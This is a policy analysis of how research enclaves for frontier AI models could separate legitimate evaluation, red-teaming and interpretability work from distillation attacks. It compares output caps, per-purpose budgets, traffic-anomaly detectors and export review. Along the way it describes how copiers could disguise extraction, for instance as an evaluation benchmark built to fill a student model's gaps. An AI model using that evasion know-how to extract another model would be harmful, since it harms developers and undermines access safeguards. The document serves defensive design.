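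This makes large models available to people who couldn't run them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 60% of those published since February 2023 still studied weak models, which scored below 40% on a general-knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%. NDIF lets researchers use much stronger ones. *Remote Execution*, a guide to lmprobe, a separate tool for training probes, shows how to do so on a 70-billion-parameter model with a few lines of code.

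NDIF's free computing is for research and education users with an American affiliation or collaborator. It hosts only models whose weights are public, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises language models with up to 405 billion parameters.

NDIF can let users save any values they choose, including raw activations, because it hosts only public models. Users can also inspect and change every step of the computation, and NNsight supports changes to weights and complete training loops. An enclave for a closed model could use the same design, but it would need its own rules for approving exports.

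Small changes to an experiment's code can greatly change how much data the server returns. In the "truth" and "lie" example, the server returns the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the prompt, and the researcher's own computer then picks the highest-scoring next token. At 2 bytes per score, that is over a megabyte of the information a copier would want. If the researcher ran that last step on the server, it would return a single token.

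## Testing whether one cap can separate research from copying

A cap on model output can separate research from copying only if it is high enough for the largest legitimate project and too low to make a useful copy:

**largest legitimate need ≤ cap < smallest copying threshold that matters**

If the largest research project needs 100 million tokens and copying takes a billion, a cap of 200 million allows the research and blocks copying. If the research needs a billion and copying takes 100 million, no cap can do both, because any cap high enough for the research is also high enough for copying.

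Testing a cap requires deciding which copying matters. About 100 of GPT-4's explanations taught a student model to sort central-bank statements by tone, but few developers would mind having that skill copied. Libon and colleagues argue that a defence against distillation is meaningful only in relation to a specific attacker, and the same is true of a cap. The two attackers worth considering are a small group that has an open model and wants to add a single valuable skill, such as contest maths, and a company that wants to improve its model at nearly everything.

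### The estimates side by side

The table gives the earlier estimates in millions of tokens. Most depend on an assumed length for each answer, so a twofold or threefold difference between rows means little. Some of the rows marked "copying" are datasets that developers built legitimately, and they indicate how much data a copier would want.

| Activity | Kind | Millions of tokens | Includes input? |
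|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-screen preference study | Research | 1.2 | No |
| Overeagerness audits, one model | Research | 3 | No |
| s1, the 1,000 examples kept | Copying | 5–10 | No |
| 2025 red-teaming competition, one model | Research | 16–82 | No |
| Anthropic's behavioural audit, one model | Research | 23 | No |
| *Risky-Bench*, one model | Research | 50 | No |
| DeepSeek's first reported campaign, at 500 tokens per exchange | Copying | 75 | No |
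| Sky-T1 or Bespoke-32B | Copying | 85–170 | No |
| Website preference data | Research | 137–343 | No |
| s1, everything generated | Copying | 300–600 | No |
| AISI's cyber challenges, one model | Research | up to 355 | No |
| AISI's five benchmarks, one model | Research | up to 550 | No |
| DeepSeek's first reported campaign, at 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange | Copying | 1,500–3,750 | No |
| HAL, nine models | Research | 2,500 | Probably some |
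| DeepSeek-R1's distilled models | Copying | 4,000–8,000 | No |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | Copying | 20,000 | No |
| AISI's five benchmarks, one model, all tokens processed | Research | up to 54,800 | Yes |
| Autoencoder for GPT-4o | Research | 136,000 | Input only |

A single cap fails to separate research from copying by a small group that wants one skill. AISI's five benchmarks may need 550 million tokens of output, while the s1 student learned contest maths from as few as 5 million. A cap would have to be at least 550 million to allow the research and below 5 million to block the copying. Even if the research estimate is ten times too high and the copying estimate ten times too low, the research would need 55 million tokens and the copying 50 million, so no cap could allow one and block the other.

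Counting input makes the overlap worse. AISI's figure rises about a hundredfold, while the s1 figure would hardly change, because a maths question is much shorter than its worked solution.

### Caps of 5 million, 1 billion and 20 billion tokens

Each of the three caps below applies to everything the model writes for one project, but not to its input. The table shows what a researcher or a copier could get under each cap.

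| Cap | Agent attempts at 25,000 tokens | Red-teaming attempts at 500 tokens | Worked solutions at 5,000–10,000 tokens | Share of the Olmo 3 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 200 | 10,000 | 500–1,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 billion | 40,000 | 2 million | 100,000–200,000 | 5% |
| 20 billion | 800,000 | 40 million | 2–4 million | 100% |

A cap of **5 million tokens** stops most research on agents. With 200 attempts and a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so an evaluator could tell a good model from a poor one but could seldom rank two good ones. At the 78,000 output tokens per task that Claude Fable 5.1 used on Artificial Analysis's index, the cap allows 64 attempts, with a margin of about 12 points. The cap also stops Anthropic's behavioural audit and the website preference study. It still allows most interpretability work, which needs little model output,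 and short red-teaming tests. If 10,000 red-teaming attempts produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

But a copier could still collect 500 to 1,000 worked solutions, depending on their length. With the shorter solutions, that is as many as in the whole s1 training set. The cap is too small to generate a larger set and select the best examples, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, but a copier who already had a list of well-chosen questions wouldn't need that step. The cap would also allow twelve runs of the 400,000-token grading scheme described earlier.

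A cap of **1 billion tokens** would allow most of the single-model projects in the table. AISI's five benchmarks would fit if output makes up 1% of all the tokens processed, but not if it makes up 2%. The cap would block a search for a one-in-a-million failure, which takes about 1.5 billion tokens for a 95% chance of finding one. It would also block a repeat of HAL with five attempts per task, which might need about 3 billion tokens of output for the nine models. Evaluations keep growing, and if the output from AISI's benchmarks merely doubled in a year, it would exceed the cap.

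Under a billion-token cap, a copier could repeat the whole s1 procedure, including the selection of examples, or collect 100 to 200 sets the size of the s1 student's training set. The cap would also allow six to twelve sets the size of the 17,000 examples used to train Sky-T1. It does block the larger reasoning sets, allowing only an eighth to a quarter of the output used to train DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and a twentieth of the Olmo 3 set.

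A cap of 20 billion tokens would stop none of the outside research in the table if it counted only output. If it counted everything the model processed, it could stop AISI's five benchmarks and would certainly stop the GPT-4o autoencoder.

This cap would also allow nearly all the copying. A copier could build a fine-tuning set as large as Olmo 3's from one project. Of the campaigns Anthropic has reported, only Alibaba's May to July campaign clearly exceeds 20 billion tokens whatever the assumed length of an exchange. A cap this high would mainly catch software errors and copiers operating on the scale of a large company.

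### Honest projects the size of a campaign

Some of the overlaps involve real campaigns. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about the middle of the higher estimate for DeepSeek's first reported campaign. This comparison is inexact because HAL's figure probably includes some input, and its nine models came from several developers, none of which would have seen the whole total. But the lower estimate, which assumes 500 tokens per exchange, puts the campaign at 75 million tokens, also close to the estimated 70 million that each of HAL's models wrote.

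Counting requests doesn't help separate research from copying. Each model in the 2025 red-teaming competition received about 82,000 attempts, which is more than half the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek and close to the 100,000 queries in the attack on Gemini that Lawfare mentions. If each attempt took two calls, such as one to use a tool and one to write the final answer, each model received about 164,000 requests, more than the DeepSeek figure.

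Researchers can reach these numbers with ordinary methods. An evaluation with 4,000 agent attempts, about as many as AISI made with each model, takes 200,000 calls at 50 calls per attempt. The activation-copying study described earlier took 160,000 runs. A cap of 150,000 calls would stop both, but it would let a copier send all 59,029 s1 questions with more than half the calls left over.

A limit on distinct prompts works better for evaluations, which tend to repeat a small number of tasks. AISI used only 398 tasks for its 3,980 attempts per model. With a cap of 500 distinct prompts, AISI could generate any number of outputs, while someone repeating the s1 project would get only half the examples and could not select them. But the cap would also stop Anthropic's audit, which used 1,150 scenarios, the collection of 6,858 website comparisons, and both red-teaming competitions, where people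 keep writing new attacks. It would still allow the smaller copying experiments in *BRIDGE*, which needed only 100 to 150 questions.

### What a cap can still prevent

A cap works better against a company that wants to copy broad ability. The Olmo 3 set is 36 times as large as the highest output estimate for AISI's five benchmarks and hundreds of times as large as a typical audit. Even the 4 to 8 billion tokens behind DeepSeek-R1's distilled models are well above what most single research projects need. A cap of 1 billion tokens would therefore separate this kind of copying from most research, though it would also block some of the largest research projects. An enclave that currently has no limit would benefit from adding this one.

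A cap also makes copying harder, mainly because it forces a copier to get more projects approved. At $10 per million output tokens, which was GPT-5's price, 20 billion tokens cost $200,000, a small sum for an AI company. Under a cap of 1 billion tokens per project, getting that many would take twenty approved projects, each with named researchers and a reviewed plan. The cap also limits the damage if one person is dishonest or one account is compromised. It treats every team alike, and software can enforce it without judging anyone's intentions.

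If the public can buy the same model with the same text-only interface, a copier has little reason to go through an enclave, so a cap adds little protection. A cap matters most for an unreleased model or for outputs the public can't see, such as full reasoning or token probabilities. A student model probably also learns more per token from those outputs, so the copying thresholds in the table may be too high for them.

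A limit per project doesn't restrain the total either. Twenty honest projects could each generate 1 billion tokens without breaking a rule, and together they would produce 20 billion, as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. To keep their total to 4 billion tokens, the low end of the range for DeepSeek-R1's distilled models, the enclave would have to limit each project to 200 million, which might be too few to run AISI's five benchmarks.

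The comparison with Olmo 3 somewhat exaggerates the risk, because research transcripts often repeat the same tasks. Twenty evaluations like AISI's, even with no tasks in common, would cover 7,960 distinct tasks, while the Olmo 3 set has 2 to 4 million examples. A student model trained on the pooled transcripts would probably get much better at certain hard tasks and learn little about everything else.

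A cap high enough to allow research can't protect narrow skills that take only a few million tokens to copy. These may well be the skills a developer most wants to keep to itself, since a copier with a limited number of tokens would use them where the student model is weakest and the teacher model is strongest.

### Judging the pattern instead of the volume

If the amount of output can't separate research from copying, the way people use the model might. Anthropic takes this view of its own traffic and names three hallmarks of a distillation attack: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model.

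In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI tell AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, throughput on the scale of a large enterprise, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. They also list round-the-clock use without the idle periods a person would leave (Paganini, 2026, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*). Another sign is thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, which the agencies describe as "far exceeding legitimate use" (SecureWorld, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*).

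An ordinary automated evaluation shows nearly all of these signs. Suppose a team with a new account runs an evaluation of 4,000 agent attempts, each making 50 calls. If a script spreads the 200,000 calls over four days, it sends about 35 a minute, day and night. The new account reaches that rate within minutes. Every attempt opens with the same instructions because the evaluator wants to change only the task. All the tasks concern software because the team is testing how well the model programs.

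The low end of "thousands to millions" is well within normal research. Dziemian and colleagues collected 271,588 attempts on just 41 tasks. The description doesn't fit an evaluator, though it may fit a customer asking for help with work.

Paganini argues that any one sign might mean nothing and that the agencies are relying on the combination. Relying on the combination is reasonable for a public service, where few customers show several signs at once. It helps much less in an enclave, because the signs have a common cause. A script that sends similar tasks as fast as the system allows will produce repetition, narrow focus, high throughput and night-time use, whether it is used for research or copying. Paganini also warns that heavy legitimate use could set off false alarms when many developers in an organisation make requests at the same time.

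Anthropic also used clues about identity successfully. It traced the campaigns partly through internet addresses and request metadata, and it noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they had shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also mentions fraudulent accounts and single accounts used at many addresses. In an enclave, the operator has already checked who the researchers are, and members of one team would normally share a budget and run their jobs together. The operator can use such clues to catch an impostor, but not to learn what a genuine researcher intends to do with the transcripts.

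### The same requests for different reasons

Research and copying requests overlap in content as much as in timing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes five common methods of copying, all of which also have benign uses. The right-hand column below lists research whose requests would look much the same.

| Copying method | What the copier asks for | Research with similar requests |
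|---|---|---|
| Extracting reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning on hard science or multimodal problems | Checking whether a model's stated reasoning is sound |
| Critiquing reasoning | Corrections to a draft chain of reasoning | Testing whether a model can find another model's mistakes |
| Autograding | Grades, with a full account of how the model judged each answer | Scoring an evaluation and checking the grader |
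| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Answers to compare with the student's own | Comparing two models on the same prompts |
| Synthetic data | Answers to carefully selected prompts | Running a benchmark and saving the transcripts |

In the fourth method, the copier gives the same prompts to teacher and student, then trains a third model, called a discriminator, to tell their answers apart. The copier trains the student until the discriminator can no longer do so. The student and discriminator both run on the copier's machines, so the developer sees only the prompts and the teacher's answers. A researcher comparing the teacher and student would send the same requests.

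A filter that treated valuable or dangerous subjects as suspicious would flag the safety evaluations that governments most want, as well as copying. The Frontier Model Forum lists four kinds of ability that copiers target: mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, the processing of images and other media, and general reasoning. It also warns that copying scientific reasoning could affect fields relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that copying coding ability could increase cybersecurity risk. Safety evaluators test models on science and coding because of these same risks.

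### Comparing traffic with normal traffic

Statistical detection looks more promising than a list of signs, at least on a public service. *DistillGuard*, which tests defences that change a model's outputs, assumes that a provider can't tell a distillation query from a legitimate one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) accepts that single queries look harmless and examines whole windows of traffic instead.

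The detector first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together. It then compares a window of recent queries with past queries that the provider trusts, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In simplified form:

**MMD² = similarity within the window + similarity within the history − 2 × similarity between them**

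Each term is an average over pairs of queries. Suppose pairs of ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.3. A window of ordinary traffic then scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. Nearly identical coding prompts might have an average similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0.2 with the history, so a window full of them would score 0.8 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. The provider sets the alarm threshold using only trusted traffic, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

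Across fourteen pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the detector caught a high share of attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It also worked when traffic from many users was mixed together. This is good evidence that copying can be detected even when each request looks normal.

However, the score measures how unusual the traffic is, and research is unusual too. If the provider compares traffic with that of ordinary customers, a benchmark of 500 similar bugs would score high for the same reason a copier's coding prompts would. An enclave could compare it with past research projects instead, but there would be far fewer of them than ordinary customers, and they would vary widely. For example, the first biology team after a year of software evaluations would look anomalous.

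The small number of copiers makes this harder. Suppose an enclave hosts 200 projects, two of them run by copiers, and a detector flags 90% of copiers and 5% of honest projects. On average, it flags 1.8 copiers and 9.9 honest projects, so about 85% of the flags are wrong. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, about half would still be wrong.

### What a false alarm does to an evaluation

An honest team that a provider blocks by mistake can at least complain. But the joint advisory also recommends subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. SecureWorld describes the options as shallower reasoning, different but still correct reasoning, and changes of style, all without telling the account holder.

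Making the model reason less deeply for an evaluator could ruin the results without anyone noticing. The model may fail tasks it can normally solve, and the evaluator would report that it is less capable, and perhaps safer, than it is. Cutting runs short had the same effect in AISI's tests.

SecureWorld reports that the agencies want companies to hide changes from suspected copiers but disclose them to AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators. The provider then has to know which group a user belongs to, and SecureWorld points out that a provider can easily misjudge a benchmarking project if it looks only at behaviour. The benefit is also doubtful, since *DistillGuard* (2026) found that defences which alter outputs are generally insufficient to prevent distillation.

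An enclave operator who sees an unusual pattern would therefore do better to ask about it than to block the project or quietly weaken the model. The operator knows whom to ask, which a public service often doesn't. An evaluator who has sent 50,000 similar prompts should be able to produce the list of tasks, the scoring code and a reason for the number of repeats. It would be harder to explain collecting 50,000 worked solutions without scoring any of them.

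## Setting separate budgets for each research purpose

A single cap has to be high enough for the most demanding project, so most other projects get far more than they need. An enclave could instead give each project its own budget, based on what the researchers plan to do. Libon and colleagues' three-part description, written for attackers, also works as a list of things to limit: calls, distinct prompts and the interface. A reviewer would probably add the number of tokens the model may write and how long the enclave keeps transcripts.

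### From a research plan to a limit

Suppose a team wants to measure how well a model fixes software bugs. In its application, the team states this purpose and plans five attempts at each of 400 public tasks at each of two reasoning levels, for a total of 4,000 attempts. Based on a pilot, the team expects each attempt to use 50 calls and 25,000 output tokens, so it requests a budget of 200,000 calls and 100 million output tokens.

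The reviewer checks whether each number follows from the purpose. Five attempts per task is reasonable, since agents' results vary. The team needs to see text and tool calls but has given no reason to see token probabilities, so the reviewer leaves those out. The limit of 400 distinct prompts should count only opening tasks, because an agent's record grows at every turn and almost every call would otherwise count as a new prompt.

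While the project runs, software compares its use with the plan. After 1,000 attempts, the log should contain about 50,000 calls and no opening prompts from outside the list. If it contained the same number of calls but 10,000 different opening prompts, the team would be well within its call limit but clearly not running the evaluation it described. This is fairer than comparing the project with ordinary customers' traffic.

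A team that needs more tokens has to request them and give a reason. If the model turned out to write 40,000 tokens per attempt, the budget would run out after 2,500 attempts, and the team would need another 60 million tokens to finish. The reviewer could confirm this from the log. A request to add 3,000 new tasks would need a better explanation, because it would give the team many more distinct solutions.

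### A sample schedule

The budgets below are illustrative and based on the estimates in earlier sections. They include no margin for error, which a reviewer would probably want to add.

| Work | Calls | Distinct prompts | Model output, input excluded | What researchers see | What the enclave keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 200,000 | 400 tasks | 100 million tokens | Text and tool calls | All transcripts for a year |
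| Red-teaming | 40,000 | 40 scenarios, with any number of attacks | 10 million tokens | Text and tool calls | All transcripts until the developer has tested its fixes |
| Preference data | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2 million tokens | Final answers only | Answers for three months, ratings indefinitely |
| Interpretability | 260,000 | 200 test prompts and 100,000 passages of existing text | 100,000 tokens | Activations from one middle layer, and some token probabilities | Activations for 30 days |

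The **evaluation** budget is the one calculated above. The enclave keeps the transcripts for a year because some problems, such as an agent acting against real people, may become apparent only after scoring is finished.

The **red-teaming** budget allows 500 attempts at each scenario, with two calls and 500 output tokens per attempt. If all 500 attempts at a scenario fail, attacks there probably succeed less than 0.6% of the time. A limit on distinct prompts would stop the work, so the enclave can limit scenarios instead by fixing the agent's instructions, tools and task and letting the red-teamer change only the attack. The developer needs the successful attacks to test its fixes, but keeping them after that is dangerous.

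For **preference data**, the model writes four answers of 500 tokens to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives raters 6,000 pairs to compare. The budget is small because someone could fine-tune a student model directly on the answers. Raters judge only the final answers, so the enclave can hide the model's reasoning. If each answer were a whole website of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the same number of answers would take 40 to 100 million tokens, and a reviewer should ask whether the study needs 1,000 prompts.

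The **interpretability** budget covers two experiments. One copies activations between 100 pairs of prompts, which takes 160,000 runs. The other trains a sparse autoencoder on 100,000 passages of 2,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens of input. The model writes only one short reply to each test prompt, so a limit on written tokens hardly matters, and the limit on what the interface shows matters much more. Researchers see token probabilities only for the 200 test prompts, because probabilities for all 200 million tokens would make good training data for a student model. They also don't see the final layer's activations, which could be used to recover the probabilities.

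A single cap that allowed all four projects would have to permit 260,000 calls and 100 million tokens. That cap would let the preference team collect 200,000 answers to 200,000 different prompts, instead of 4,000 answers to 1,000 prompts. Under the schedule, only the evaluator gets 100 million tokens, and has to use them on 400 tasks.

### What research programmes offer now

No public research programme appears to set numerical budgets by purpose. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, covers ten programmes, including the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government scheme that shares computing and models with researchers. The three largest developers mainly give researchers credits, which limit spending.

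| Programme | Support | Applications reviewed | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 for 12 months | Every three months | Researchers in supported countries, especially those with few resources |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 per project | Monthly | Any researcher outside the excluded countries |
| Gemini Academic Program | Credits and higher rate limits | Monthly | People at academic institutions |

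OpenAI lists the subjects it wants to support, such as interpretability and misuse, but offers the same maximum for all of them and doesn't renew grants. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its maximum from $20,000 (*Expanding support for scientists*). It has a separate programme that gives free credits for safety and alignment research. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers higher rate limits as well as credits. Google grants and withdraws both at its discretion, according to a copy of the terms on Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site for app developers.

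Even the smallest of these grants could pay for some copying. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, $1,000 buys up to 100 million tokens, at least ten times as many as in the s1 training set. At the $75 per million that Claude Opus 4.1 cost, $50,000 buys up to 667 million. Agent work would use much of the money for input, but a copier sending short maths questions would spend very little on it. The grants' potential use for copying matters less than it seems, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits are for models that anyone in a supported country can pay to use.

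Some parts of the budgeting procedure already exist. Anthropic asks research groups whose needs change to submit an updated application, and a team would request a larger budget in roughly the same way. Anthropic also limits access by field, though it does so by restricting which models researchers can use. When it expanded its science programmes, it restricted biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it built a separate access scheme for more capable models.

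However, approval and monitoring are poorly connected. According to Anthropic's help page, red-teamers in the science programme are not exempt from its usage policy, and Anthropic will act against any account whose prompts break the rules too often. A red-teamer could therefore receive a grant for a project and then lose their account for carrying it out.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that researchers fill in a form in advance with their names, API key, institution, research focus, sensitive topics and timetable. If the company's systems flagged the account, staff could check its activity against the form. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days. The form has no entry for the amount of output. Adding the expected number of calls, prompts and tokens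 would turn it into something close to a budget for each research purpose.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, match the depth of access to the level of risk. For a minor update, an evaluator might only send prompts and read replies. For a model with a big jump in abilities, the evaluator would also get some internal information, such as token probabilities, and for the largest jumps, full access to activations and fine-tuning. A reviewer could use these levels to choose an interface, but the levels don't specify how much output an evaluator can collect. Charnock and colleagues also warn that rate limits may prevent evaluators who have only the public version of a model from getting statistically significant results.

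### Plans written to pass review

Someone trying to copy a model can also write a research plan. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". It didn't publish how many of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the three campaigns came through research programmes.

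A copier who saw the sample schedule would apply as an evaluator, because evaluators get the most output. The copier could then submit a "benchmark" of 400 questions chosen to fill gaps in a student model, and run it as planned. Comparing use with the plan would not reveal the copying, and 400 worked solutions could be enough to teach the student model a narrow skill.

The reviewer can make this harder by asking for a published task list, a scoring program and a reason for each setting. These checks would stop a lazy copier and force a careful one to use tasks that other people chose. They wouldn't stop someone willing to train on a well-known benchmark of hard problems.

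Honest plans have a similar weakness, because a transcript is just as useful for training whatever the reason for collecting it. If half of the 4,000 attempts in the bug-fixing evaluation pass, the team has 2,000 checked solutions to at most 400 problems, and a colleague could fine-tune a model on them a year later. The budget limits how much material exists, but only its retention entry affects what happens to that material afterwards.

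Laboratories can also combine their budgets, as they can with any per-project limit. Four laboratories with evaluation budgets could cover 1,600 different tasks and exchange files, so the operator should keep a running total across laboratories that counts new tasks separately from repeats.

### Work that can't be estimated in advance

Evaluators know their task list before they start, but red-teamers and interpretability researchers often don't know what they will find. A surprising result on the second day may be worth more than the rest of the plan. If these researchers have to estimate in advance how many outputs they need, they will either request far too many or avoid the more open-ended questions.

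A small exploratory budget, granted without a detailed plan, would help researchers who cannot yet estimate how much output they need. With a million output tokens, a red-teamer could make 2,000 attempts of 500 tokens each and then write a proper estimate. Someone trying to copy the model could use the same budget to collect 100 to 200 worked solutions, a tenth to a fifth of the number in the s1 training set. That risk is acceptable for most skills, but not all, and the operator would have to stop people from collecting one exploratory budget after another.

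A justified budget increase can still be large. Suppose 500 attempts at a scenario produce no failures, and the red-teamer wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That takes about 3,000 attempts, so 2,500 more are needed, or 1.25 million tokens. Doing this for all 40 scenarios would add 50 million tokens, five times the original budget.

Slow decisions could make such requests pointless. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a monthly review would be too slow for them. The operator could automatically approve some increases, such as up to twice the planned number of repeats, since repeats of the same tasks teach a student relatively little. A person would review requests for new prompts or a deeper interface, and should answer within a day or so.

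### Who gets approved

Someone has to judge whether a plan is credible, and plans from famous universities are easier to believe. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into the company's programmes, while people without connections may never get a reply. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, which they acknowledge are an imperfect sample.

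The published terms give the concern some support. Anthropic scores applicants partly on their credentials and doesn't reply individually to those it turns down. Its official rules let it choose researchers and set the size of each award at its sole discretion. Google requires an academic affiliation. By contrast, OpenAI especially wants early-stage researchers with little money, but its programme offers the least.

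Separate budgets for each research purpose could put unknown researchers at a greater disadvantage. Under a single cap, an unknown researcher who is granted access has the same allowance as everyone else. With a budget for each project, the reviewer also decides how much each researcher gets, and a well-known laboratory may find it easier to justify a large budget. Experienced teams also have earlier projects to base their estimates on.

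Researchers have another reason to want an outside reviewer. A detailed plan shows the developer which tests are coming, and a developer that controls the budget could cut the tests most likely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to limit research on the grounds that it goes against their interests. They also propose letting universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers, with each institution having its own API keys and taking responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

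This would reduce favouritism by companies, but it could still exclude people without an institution. Longpre and colleagues' criteria for protecting a flagged account include affiliation with a recognised research institution. Yet one of their examples of useful outside research comes from an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator could plagiarise existing work, and whose account the company then repeatedly suspended. An enclave could give the exploratory budget to anyone who passes an identity check, publish its criteria for larger budgets, and explain any refusals. That would still favour established teams, but newcomers could build a record.

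Researchers outside such programmes have few protections. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), which examines independent evaluation of health chatbots, concludes that researchers have no reliable way to get permission for large-scale testing through a chatbot's website. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection hinder this testing, and testing through the API may miss how the public version behaves.

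### When the research is itself distillation

Some researchers openly want to train a student model. They might be studying how distillation works, testing defences against it, or building a small model for a task that is too expensive to run on a large one. Their requests look like copying because copying is their stated purpose, so comparing their use with that purpose can't settle whether to allow it.

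Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026) that such work is common among outside researchers, including academics. Toner says people largely consider it legitimate as long as the researchers aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. Toner also expects many measures against harmful distillation to wrongly flag legitimate activity.

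Companies' terms draw a similar line. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service to develop competing models. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (May 2026) that companies have mostly not enforced such terms, and that most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled a closed model to some extent. Lambert's own team trained its Olmo models on outputs from a mix of open and closed models.

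It can be hard even to say what counts as a copy. In one of Lambert's examples, a team uses a GPT model to create training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text. The tool then processes a huge number of documents, and the team trains a third model on the cleaned text. GPT contributed indirectly to the third model, though that model's training data may contain no text that GPT wrote.

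The US government has so far concentrated on large campaigns. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 addresses "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign groups, mainly in China, that use proxy accounts and get around models' safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government commits to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. An academic who trains a small student model on a few thousand answers is doing something very different from the campaigns the memorandum describes.

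Congress may go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill that would create a public list of those responsible for extraction attacks and authorise sanctions against them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in July that the bill should explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. Lambert worries that a hasty response could, in effect, ban Chinese open models whose makers had abused American APIs. Western academics and small companies would lose models they depend on, and the Chinese developers would probably keep distilling.

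For an enclave, Toner's test is more useful than a limit on tokens because it concerns what happens to the student model. A reviewer can ask which model the team will train, what skill it will be trained on, who will be able to use it, and whether the team will publish its weights. A team that wants to measure how quickly a student improves could train it inside the enclave, report the scores, and then delete the student. A team that wants to publish the student's weights needs the developer's agreement, since a competitor could download and build on them.

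Many distillation studies don't need a closed teacher. Libon and colleagues tested a defence against distillation using an openly available 7-billion-parameter teacher and 5,231 maths questions, and anyone can repeat that work without permission. A reviewer should therefore ask why an open teacher wouldn't be enough. Good reasons include testing whether a particular closed model's defences work, or whether its dangerous skills carry over to a student.

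The enclave's contract should state what the team may do with the outputs, because the law may not otherwise restrict their use. The Institute for Law & AI points out that trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can obtain a public model's ordinary outputs. A developer might have a stronger case over an unreleased model's outputs if it had shown them only to named researchers under a duty of confidence, but it would still have to discover that someone had used them.

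## Keeping outputs inside the enclave and limiting what leaves

Outputs can stay inside an enclave, which avoids relying on a contract. Researchers generate, grade and analyse text there, and take out only results that someone has checked. The limit then applies to how much they export, and they can generate as much as the computing budget allows.

Most evaluations and red-teaming can work this way because the results are tiny compared with the transcripts.

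### From transcript to approved export

Take the bug-fixing evaluation from the sample schedule, with 4,000 attempts at 400 tasks. The work would go through these steps:

1. The team brings in its tasks and scoring code, and the operator records what came in.
2. The model attempts the tasks, and the enclave stores every transcript.
3. The team scores the attempts, looks for errors and draws its charts inside the enclave.
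4. The team chooses the files it wants to release and explains what each one contains.
5. Software checks the file types, measures the uncompressed size and adds it to the team's running total.
6. A trained checker reviews the files, and a second checker reviews whatever the first one approves.
7. The operator releases the files and keeps a copy, with a record of who approved them.

The enclave needs every tool that must read a transcript. For this evaluation, that means isolated machines for the agents to work on, the software tests, and a way to search the results. Researchers who can't search their transcripts inside the enclave have a good reason to ask to take them out. Storage isn't a problem, since 4,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each fit in 1.6 gigabytes. Interpretability teams need much more storage, plus chips and a way to run their own code next to the model, as NDIF provides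 for open models.

Graders are harder to arrange. A program can test a bug fix, but many evaluations need a language model to judge the answers. The enclave can run an open model as the grader or use the model under study, which may grade its own work too leniently. If the team uses another company's closed model instead, every grading request sends a transcript to that company's servers. Grading all 4,000 attempts that way would export 400 million tokens before the team had requested any file release. Sending transcripts to human experts would also export them, so the experts have to read them inside the enclave.

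### Converting a file size into tokens

Export systems usually measure files in bytes. English text takes about 4 bytes per token, so dividing the number of bytes by four gives a rough token count. The last column below shows how many worked solutions of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens would fit in a file of each size.

| Export | Size | Tokens | Room for worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results table | 50 kilobytes | 12,500 | 1–2 |
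| 50 excerpts of 1,000 tokens | 200 kilobytes | 50,000 | 5–10 |
| Text file | 10 megabytes | 2.5 million | 250–500 |
| 50 transcripts of 100,000 tokens | 20 megabytes | 5 million | 500–1,000 |
| Text file | 100 megabytes | 25 million | 2,500–5,000 |

A limit of 100 megabytes allows two and a half to five times as much text as the s1 student model needed to learn contest maths.

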